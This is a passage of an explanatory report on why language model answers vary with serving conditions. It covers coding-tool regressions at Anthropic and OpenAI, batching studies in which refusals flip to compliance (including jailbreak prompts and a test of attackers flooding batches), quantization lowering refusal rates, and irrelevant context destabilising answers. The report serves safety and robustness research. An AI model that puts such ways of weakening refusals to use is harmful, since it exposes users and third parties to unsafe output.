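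Because of a bug, the program removed Claude's earlier reasoning again at every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program removed even the current turn's reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated removals also prevented the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

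Suppose two programmers have identical sessions, but one takes a 59-minute lunch and the other a 61-minute lunch. The correct next edit is the same for both, but only the first programmer's model would still have all its earlier reasoning. Even without the bug, the first answer after the longer lunch would have lacked that reasoning, so the design itself made the model's behaviour depend to some extent on the length of the break.

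These idle sessions were routine for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones.

The third change was a style instruction that affected coding quality. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's text. The line instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. In one evaluation it caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although a limit on commentary shouldn't affect whether the code works. The models had perhaps been using the text between tool calls to work out their next step. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

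### Why testing missed the faults

Before the 2025 incidents, Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them first to small "canary" groups. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy.

A routing fault can easily be too small to detect in average accuracy. Suppose misrouted requests were 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. Average accuracy would fall by 0.08 points if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% were. On a 1,000-question test that the model answers about 70% correctly, the difference between two runs can have a standard error of up to 2 points from sampling alone. One run could therefore easily miss even the 1.6-point drop in the worst hour, and a test whose requests never reached the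 wrong servers could not detect the fault.

A small canary group may not produce the batch sizes that trigger a bug in full service. A change can also be harmful only in combination with an older fault, as the load-balancing change seems to have been. Engineers considered that change routine, so they did not immediately connect it with the sharp rise in complaints on 29 August. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

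After these incidents, Anthropic said it had built evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and planned better tools for tracing user complaints. But checks on the servers alone could not catch the faults of 2026, which came from changes to Claude Code and related products. Those faults did not affect customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API.

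The idle-session bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause.

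The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, and engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a wider set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time. Tests of the effort setting did show a slight loss of performance, so the mistake was misjudging how much it would matter to users.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It plans to evaluate every system prompt change separately for each model, and to wait before gradually introducing any change that might reduce intelligence. It also found that Opus 4.7 could spot the idle-session bug when reviewing the original code with all the relevant files, but Opus 4.6 could not.

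### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Engineers built statistical models of how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour. The possible predictors included the time of day, the type of hardware and the group of servers. The engineers also evaluated Codex on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them.

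OpenAI gives no figure for the loss and reports no effect of time of day. It also does not say whether the older machines handled a larger share of requests at busy times, which would have made answers depend on load. OpenAI was also introducing a load-balancing change to reduce delays under load, but the report does not mention switching to a weaker fallback model or reducing reasoning effort at busy times.

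A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose, could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also found that performance fell each time Codex compacted a long conversation, replacing it with a summary so that work could continue. Two extra newlines in the hidden description of the tools had no effect on performance.

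To investigate, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same set-up as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn on experimental changes for some users. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the request. The investigation may still have missed a fault in Codex releases from 1 October 2025 onwards, which a user, johnzfitch, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. He reported it in January 2026, and developers fixed it a day later.

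### Deliberate trade-offs under load

An operator can have good reasons to reduce reasoning when servers are busy. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compares answers with and without extended reasoning when each decision has a deadline. The share of reasoned answers that were valid and arrived in time fell from about 79% with 8 requests running at once to 1.4% with 56. Answers without extended reasoning always met the deadline, although their average delay rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

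If late answers are worthless, switching off extended reasoning above some level of load would give users many more useful answers. The same question would then get a different kind of answer at busy times, but the operator would know when the switch happens, could test both modes and could tell users about it, none of which is possible with an unnoticed bug that depends on batch size. Users might also lose little from the switch. Even with 8 requests running, reasoning slightly improved decisions when answers arrived in time, but it did not improve the results of the decisions actually carried out.

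Providers can also limit the number of answers instead of reducing their quality. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did this openly in March 2026. Between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, individual subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster than before, and the company expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not otherwise have reached. This policy depends on the time of day because demand does, but it need not change any answer a user receives.

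### User audits and the time of day

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, produced the most detailed user audit of Claude Code in April 2026. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to VentureBeat. An unsigned vibecodehq blog post, *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, reports that Laurenzo found Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited until mid-February, but only 2.0 by mid-March. She also estimated that the length of its reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February.

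In a reply on Hacker News, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, attributed the shorter reasoning to two product changes. On 9 February Anthropic began letting the model decide how long to reason, and it later made medium effort the default, a change Cherny dated to 3 March. The March change came too late to explain a fall by the end of February. None of the three causes in Anthropic's later postmortem had begun by then either, so the February change is the company's only stated explanation for the early fall. According to vibecodehq, Cherny also acknowledged that under the new system the model sometimes did no reasoning on turns that needed it.

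The audit also reported that reasoning was shortest at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, which Laurenzo took as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to load. In the thread where bcherny replied, a co-author of the audit claimed outright that the company had done so. But those hours match peak demand poorly. Anthropic's peak-hour limits applied in the morning, Pacific time. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), which analyses a year of requests to a service with hundreds of models, found the most traffic in the afternoon and evening by Universal Time (UTC), especially on weekdays, whereas 5 p.m. Pacific time in late March is midnight UTC.

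The time-of-day pattern has other possible explanations. Some hours will show shorter reasoning than others by chance. The team may also have given Claude different work in the evening, which would change how long it reasoned, since the model sets its own reasoning length. The audit also had to estimate that length from an attached signature, because Anthropic had by then hidden the reasoning text. The two had a correlation of 0.971 in earlier sessions where both were available, but the estimate assumes that this relationship continued to hold.

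Some other evidence of decline was even weaker. VentureBeat describes a widely shared claim that Opus 4.6's score on a test of hallucination (made-up content) had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. However, the first run used 6 tasks and the second used 30, and on the 6 tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also mentions the possibility that users notice more flaws as they get used to a model. This could explain a vague sense of decline, but not the faults that Anthropic later confirmed.

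Testing models repeatedly on a fixed task avoids some of these problems. *GardenBench* (2026) tested many models every day and found slight fluctuations in all of them during the second half of August 2026, with the largest in two DeepSeek models. On two days GPT-5.5 outscored the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been ahead earlier in the period. Sampling noise can also reverse the order of two models with similar scores, and daily averages hide any difference between busy and quiet hours.

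*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on the same machine-learning task over five days to compare weekdays with a weekend. The service responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but average performance stayed relatively stable. Five days is too short to rule out a small effect.

The earlier GPT-4o study by Tschisgale and Wulff had far more data, and its fitted daily and weekly rhythms together moved the score by 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to lower-precision copies of the model, but they have no evidence that the company did either, and the paper includes no reply from OpenAI. They propose running the same task on a locally hosted model, on servers that no one else uses. If a similar rhythm appeared there, load from other users could not be causing it.

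## Can batching change whether a model refuses?

Suppose someone asks a model how to open a locked car without the key. The user may own the car or be a thief, so the model could reasonably help or refuse. Its first word can determine which it does, since "Sure" is likely to lead to instructions and "I" to "I can't help with that". If these two words have nearly equal logits under greedy decoding, a rounding difference between two batches can change which one the model writes.

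Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) gives a worked example. When the server processes the prompt alone, the word that begins a refusal has a logit of 3.21 and the word that begins an answer has 3.18, so the model refuses. In a batch, rounding changes the logits to 3.19 and 3.20, and the model complies. If the user had asked for help building a bomb, the refusal word's logit might be several points higher than the other, a gap far too large for rounding to reverse.

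Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close such ties have to be. They compared 32,640 next-token choices that a small Qwen model made both alone and in a batch of 32. The top choice changed in 62 cases, all with the two leading logits less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the 32,640 choices were that close. No choice changed when they ran the same text alone a second time. Their result supports the explanation, but they used ordinary text and did not test refusals.

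Server batching is different from batch prompting, in which a user puts several questions into one prompt and the model reads them all, because in server batching the model does not read the other requests in the batch. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that with batch prompting, a model may answer a harmful question it would otherwise refuse if the prompt also contains harmless ones.

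### Study A: three small models

Most of the evidence about refusals comes from one independent researcher. Kadadekar's ICML workshop paper, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), combines four studies, A to D. In each, Kadadekar gave models the same prompts under different batch conditions, with greedy decoding, and counted how often the answer's label flipped. The details are in technical reports published under the name Banterhearts Research Lab.

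The safety prompts include openly harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals), and questions that invite stereotypes or common misconceptions. A safety flip is therefore not always a change between refusing and complying. The capability prompts are multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science.

Study A covered 31,410 scored rows from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on a laptop GPU. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affects safety more than capability.

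Much of this difference came from scoring errors. A program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". According to *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the program initially failed to recognise curly apostrophes, and this error accounted for 5 of 49 apparent flips. One reviewer then read 63 candidate rows and judged only 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words.

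Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) multiplies a safety flip rate of about 0.6% by this 27% to get the corrected rate of 0.16%. The same correction would reduce the paper's 0.51% to 0.14%, the same as the capability rate. The excess of safety flips therefore nearly disappears. The paper gives no corrected capability rate, but a program can probably read the letter of a multiple-choice answer more reliably than it can recognise a refusal.

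In a smaller rerun, Kadadekar again found about four times as many safety flips as capability flips, 1.68% against 0.42%. But Kadadekar had chosen the 187 prompts partly because they had flipped before or had borderline scores. The rerun was likely to repeat the earlier pattern, so its rates do not apply to ordinary prompts.

Kadadekar also checked whether the flips came from the way the test sent its requests. The main test sent separate requests at the same time, while the check sent a list of prompts in a single call. The check produced safety flips in 0.80% of cases and agreed with the main test 99.4% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because most prompts never flip. Two unrelated sets of flips, at rates of 0.51% and 0.80%, would agree on 98.7% of prompts.

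### Study B: fifteen models

Study B extended the test to 15 models on a server GPU. The safety flip rate ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama to 2.39% for phi-2. Overall, 0.75% of safety labels and 0.80% of capability labels flipped, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.94. According to Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), this ratio was 1.36 among the first seven models and 0.78 among the eight added later, so which kind of label seemed more likely to flip depended on the models chosen.

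Even among the first seven, safety prompts flipped more often than capability questions only because of the misconception questions. 2.7% of these flipped, compared with 0.8% of jailbreaks, 0.5% of capability questions, 0.3% of openly harmful requests and 0.2% of stereotype questions. Without the misconception questions, the safety rate would fall from 0.63% to about 0.39%, below the capability rate of 0.47%. The technical reports count the misconception questions as safety prompts, but the workshop paper's appendix lists them as a capability control.

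The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was the share of its outputs whose wording changed at all (correlation 0.909). Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. The two rates didn't always rise together. For example, batching changed more of StableLM's outputs than Qwen2.5-1.5B's (13.3% versus 9.4%), but StableLM had the lower safety flip rate (0.38% versus 0.98%). The type of safety training a model had received showed no detectable relationship with its flip rate, though 15 models are too few to rule one out.

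*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that TinyLlama-1.1B refuses few harmful requests to begin with. It therefore has few refusals that could change to compliance, so its flip rate of zero does not mean it is safe.

Larger batches did not cause more flips. Among the first seven models, the safety flip rate was 0.85% in batches of 4 and 0.58% in batches of 2, 8, 16 and 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the logit changes varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Neither result suggests that a very busy server is riskier than a slightly busy one.

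Study B used only automatic labels. If those labels were wrong as often as in Study A, the real safety flip rate would be about 0.2%.

### Study C: other users' jailbreaks

In Study C, Kadadekar tested whether an attacker could make a model less safe for other users by flooding a service with jailbreaks. The three models from Study A answered 468 safety prompts alone and alongside seven other requests. The seven were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mix of the two, or requests likely to cause refusals.

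The content of the other requests made no detectable difference to the overall rate of safe answers. The largest change was in Llama-3.2-3B, which gave safe answers to 361 prompts when they were run alone and 356 when they were batched with jailbreaks, a difference of about one percentage point. But the study could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 points.

Kadadekar could also confirm that the server had batched the requests together in only 22.1% of the cases checked. If the requests in the other cases were not batched together, a true drop of 10 points would appear as about 2.2 points, and the study would probably miss it.

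More worryingly, 28 of 31 flips went from safe to unsafe. This total covers three of the four kinds of batch. In the fourth, which included requests likely to cause refusals, 8 flips went from safe to unsafe and 3 went the other way. Kadadekar compared every kind of batch with the same solo answers, so a single borderline prompt could count several times.

Banterhearts Research Lab says it also added the test of direction after collecting the data. Only one of the test's four results remains significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. The flips are nearly balanced in comparisons between different kinds of batch, so any lean in one direction seems to come from batching itself and not from the content of the other prompts in the batch.

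It is also unclear how Kadadekar scored the answers. According to the paper's appendix, a language model judged them, but according to the technical report, only the phrase-matching program did. If the technical report is right, some of the 31 flips may again be refusals in different words.

### Study D: batch-invariant kernels

To test the cause directly in Study D, Kadadekar took 55 rows whose labels had flipped in Study A and reran them on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and the wording changed in 25 rows, but with batch-invariant kernels, neither the labels nor the wording changed in any row. If both types of kernel were equally likely to cause a flip, all 22 flips would occur with the same type only about once in two million tries. Scoring errors can't explain the difference, because even the wording stayed the same with batch-invariant kernels.

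This is good evidence that the standard kernels caused the flips in these rows, but few of them involved refusals. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026), 10 of the 22 flips were on stereotype questions, 8 on misconception questions and only 4 on jailbreaks. None of the 11 capability rows flipped.

Kadadekar chose all 55 rows because they had flipped before, so the 40% rate does not estimate the share of all prompts at risk. Suppose 55 prompts out of 10,000 flip in a first test, and 22 of those flip again in a second. The repeat flips are 0.22% of all the prompts. This figure leaves out any prompts that would flip only in the second test.

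### Why the direction of the flips changes

Kadadekar suggests that the direction of flips depends on which models are tested. But the three models in Study C were also in Study B, where their flips were strongly skewed in the opposite direction. The table shows the number of safety flips in each study, including all four kinds of batch in Study C.

| Test | GPU | Became less safe | Became safer |
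|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, three models | Laptop | 26 | 18 |
| Study B, the same three models | Server | 7 | 36 |
| Study B, all 15 models | Server | 81 | 159 |
| Study C, the same three models | Laptop | 36 | 6 |
| Study D, the same three models | H100 | 8 | 14 |

The three models leaned towards unsafe answers on the laptop GPU and towards safe answers on the other two GPUs. Study D shows this difference even within the same rows. Of the 22 rows that flipped on the H100, 13 had become less safe in the original test, but only 8 became less safe on the H100.

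One possible explanation is that the GPU affects the solo answer as well as the batched one. When a model answers a borderline prompt alone, rounding can determine whether it refuses. If it refuses, a flip in a batch can only make the answer less safe, and the reverse is true if it complies. Another GPU may round differently and produce the opposite solo answer to the same prompt. Since each prompt can count several times, a handful of borderline prompts could produce an imbalance as large as 36 to 6. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the studies also differed in other ways, such as batch size.

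*Technical Report 143* proposes instead that safety training leaves more borderline refusals than borderline compliances, so random disturbances mostly turn refusals into compliances. If that were the main reason, the same three models should have shifted towards unsafe answers on the other GPUs too.

### How much a low flip rate matters

If the corrected rate of 0.16% held for a service that received a million similar safety prompts a day, batching would change about 1,600 answers a day. Some would change from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe, so there would be fewer than 1,600 additional unsafe answers. If the two directions were balanced, the number of unsafe answers would stay the same, but some of them would go to different users. Even without batching, the three models in Study C gave unsafe answers to between 20% and 34% of the safety prompts.

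The rate matters more to someone who needs the model to refuse a particular request every time. A tester who sends a dangerous prompt alone and sees a refusal can't be certain the model will also refuse it in a batch. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the batch settings and kernels that the service uses.

These rates can't be applied to frontier services. Kadadekar tested small and medium-sized models at temperature 0, while frontier services run much bigger models across many chips and usually sample their answers. At temperature 1, batching would lower the probability of refusal in the worked example above by only about one percentage point, from just over half. A user who sent the same prompt twice would get one refusal and one answer about half the time, regardless of the batch.

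Larger models might refuse more firmly, which would reduce flips. But reasoning models produce longer outputs, which would give flips more chances to occur. Study C also can't rule out that other users' content has an effect in mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits, because none of its three models uses a mixture of experts.

A small change in the set-up can hide the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one small model was batch-invariant at every batch size they tried with 512-token texts. With 384-token texts, it was batch-invariant in batches of 32 but not of 8 or 16. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated Kadadekar's refusal tests or run them on a larger scale.

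Kadadekar considers batching a smaller risk than quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and advises operators to test quantization first. Banterhearts Research Lab puts the difference at about a hundredfold. The quantization figures measure overall loss of safety, while the batching figures count flips in both directions. Counting both directions makes batching look worse, so the ranking still holds.

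Other results also show large effects from quantization. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, 4-bit quantization lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate by 18.5 points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports nine cases in which refusals fell by at least 10 points while general answer quality held steady or improved.

If every user gets the same quantized copy, an operator can measure this loss before release. Quantization makes refusals depend on load only if the service switches to a more compressed copy when it is busy. If that copy refused 18.5 points less often, the effect of load would be far larger than any effect in Kadadekar's batching studies.

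## Does irrelevant text change a model's answers?

Irrelevant text in a prompt is part of the model's input, unlike the other requests in its batch. Early work on the effect of such text used distracting sentences. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems and found that it greatly reduced accuracy. For example, a problem might say that Maria buys three boxes of 12 pencils and that her brother is nine, then ask how many pencils she has. The brother's age doesn't affect the answer, but a model may still use it in the calculation. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the distractions more precisely and found that they affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic.

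The brother's age looks as if it could matter, so these errors may only show that the model misjudged what was relevant. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using meaningless text.

### Measuring the change on each question

Zhang and colleagues took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard; and SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts. They took another 190 from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. They made ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each from random strings of letters such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", leaving out any strings that are common in English.

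Each model answered every question 20 times with no added context and twice after each of the ten contexts, at temperature 1. Six of the eight models had reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in the other two, so they used their lowest reasoning setting.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly on its own, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when context $j$ comes first. With $M$ contexts, the change on question $i$ is

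$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Zhang and colleagues summarise these changes over all $N$ questions in three ways:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i| \qquad \mathcal{W} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst } m} \Delta_i$$

The mean change $\Delta$ is the change in the average score. Instability $\mathcal{I}$ is the average size of the score changes on individual questions, ignoring their direction. Worst-tail degradation $\mathcal{W}$ is the average loss on the $m$ questions whose scores fell the most. Zhang and colleagues set $m$ to 10% of the questions.

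Suppose a test has four questions, and irrelevant text changes the probability of a correct answer by −0.4, +0.4, 0 and 0. The mean change is 0, so the average score stays the same. Instability is (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.2, and the worst quarter of the test, which is one question, loses 0.4.

Instability can still miss some coupling, because $\Delta_i$ averages over the contexts first. If one context raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, $\Delta_i$ for that question is zero.

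### Subtracting the effect of chance

Measured instability would be above zero even if irrelevant text had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in both conditions, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Worst-tail degradation is also inflated by chance, because the questions with the largest measured losses tend to be those with the worst luck.

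Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, which simulates experiments by resampling the 20 answers that the model gave to each question without context. For each question, they draw 20 of these answers at random, with replacement, to serve as the baseline. They then draw ten pairs from the same 20 answers to stand in for the answers with context. Since both groups come from the same answers, any difference between them is due to chance. They calculate instability and worst-tail degradation in 1,000 such experiments and subtract the averages from the real measurements.

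The correction is large. On GPQA, it reduces GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation from 28.9 points to 12.2.

The correction can also remove too much. Chance inflates the measured size of a change most when the true change is near zero. If the true change is a fall of 50 points, chance is about as likely to make it look smaller as larger. For example, the corrected results for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA have a mean change of −2.1 points but an instability of only 1.2. This is impossible for the true values, because instability is the average size of the changes, which is never less than the size of the average change.

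Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked worst-tail degradation by using half of the answers to pick the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the first half would not inflate the result. This gave a higher figure than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, it gave a loss of 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4. The interval is wide partly because the worst tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions.

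### Stable averages and unstable questions

The table shows the GPQA results with the noise floor subtracted. Accuracy is a percentage, and the other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
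| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average score moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests, but its score on the worst tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's average score on GPQA fell by 3 points, while its score on the worst tenth fell by 53.2.

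Some averages changed, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA. A model with low instability is also not always robust. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so few correct answers could become wrong.

Adding irrelevant text changed some of GPT-5.4's answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. When asked for 22/2 + 9 without context, it began with 19, then corrected itself and chose 20. After a page of pseudo-words, it worked out that 22/2 is 11, added 9 and got 19. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without context, but correctly chose E with context.

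Zhang and colleagues had another model classify GPT-5.4's errors on the questions that changed most. On MMLU-Pro, miscalculations made up 62% of the errors that appeared when context was added and 37% of those that disappeared. Answering a different problem from the one asked made up 6% of the new errors and 21% of those that disappeared.

The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Any two models shared about 8 of their 50 most degraded questions, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Sampling noise can't explain the low correlation, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's answers into two halves and compared the changes between them, the average correlation was 0.73.

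It is hard to predict from the question alone which answers will change. Answers to ambiguously worded questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers tended to change more when the model was already uncertain (correlation 0.21), but this uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

### What kind of text, and how much

Pseudo-words are unlikely in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random tokens, unrelated webpages, and a conversation in which it had answered 20 other questions. All three caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. Different types of text affected some of the same questions, with an average correlation between types of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

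Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5's stopped at about 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with a short preamble therefore reveals little about which answers a long one will change.

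Long prompts can also cause errors because the model fails to find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this failure from the effect of length itself. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at the greatest length, about as well as without the essays. Yet when it was asked to solve the problems, its accuracy was 24.2% lower with the essays than without them. The recitation shows that the model could find the facts, though it may not have done so when solving the problems.

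Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, which contain nothing to distract the model, and accuracy still fell. They also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model then processed only the facts and the question, but their positions were still separated by the length of the filler. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 19.6 points from 86.1%, and Mistral-7B's fell by 15.1 points from 64.5%. Failure to find the facts among other text can't explain this loss, because the model had no other text to attend to.

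These two models are small and date from 2024. GPT-4o was less affected, and its score fell by at most 8.5 points on any of four tests with up to 30,000 spaces. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the average effect on the best current models is even smaller, at least when 10,000 tokens are placed before the whole question.

### Reasoning as a partial remedy

Letting a model reason before it answers makes it less sensitive to irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, where worst-tail degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6. Reasoning may be less useful for recalling facts than for catching arithmetic errors.

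For GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort sharply reduced both measures compared with no reasoning. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, the miscalculations had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes answered the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Irrelevant text can also make a model reason less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a chat, or together with another problem. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, adding the Shakespeare passage reduced the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. In a repeated test of two other models on 30 of these problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

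Shorter reasoning did not always reduce accuracy much. The largest reduction in reasoning length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA when the problem was the second in a chat, but accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Perhaps the model had been checking easy answers more often than necessary.

The two studies' results differ on how much irrelevant text harms gpt-oss-120b's accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues found that Shakespeare lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 78.3% to 57.6%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that pseudo-words lowered it by only 2.1 points. Reasoning effort may explain part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues used the lowest setting for this test, which left little reasoning to cut. When they used high effort on MMLU-Pro, pseudo-words shortened the model's reasoning by 20%, but accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4's reasoning at high effort instead became about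 10% longer. The type of text probably matters too, but neither study tested both Shakespeare and pseudo-words.

To find out why reasoning gets shorter, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written after irrelevant text, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it was also less likely to write words such as "wait" that often begin a check. The earlier reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the irrelevant text itself must have made the model stop sooner.

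Irrelevant text also made Qwen3-32B more confident. When the model rated reasoning it had produced without irrelevant text, it gave the highest confidence score in 62.0% of cases. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens in the prompt, it gave the same reasoning the highest score in 90.4% of cases.

Asking for more effort did not solve the problem. When the prompt demanded maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer both with and without the Shakespeare text, but the text still shortened its reasoning by 51%, the same share as before. Forcing a second check helped more, especially if the irrelevant text was removed first. When Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma 4 31B's reasoning, its accuracy was 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt and 71.8% with it removed, compared with 72.7% on the problems alone.

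### Instability during training

Better models are not always more stable. Zhang and colleagues followed Olmo-3-7B through training, using copies that its developers had published from many stages. With open models like this one, they could read the probability of the correct option directly, which avoided sampling noise.

Instability appeared gradually during pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, as its test scores improved. It rose substantially during fine-tuning on example answers, although accuracy changed only modestly. It rose again when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. Gemma-4-12B showed a similar pattern. Over the training that followed pretraining, its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

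The training also changed which questions were affected. The correlation between the changes in the two versions of Gemma was only 0.01, so a developer who identifies the affected questions before the final training may have to identify them again afterwards.

### Searching for text that steers a model

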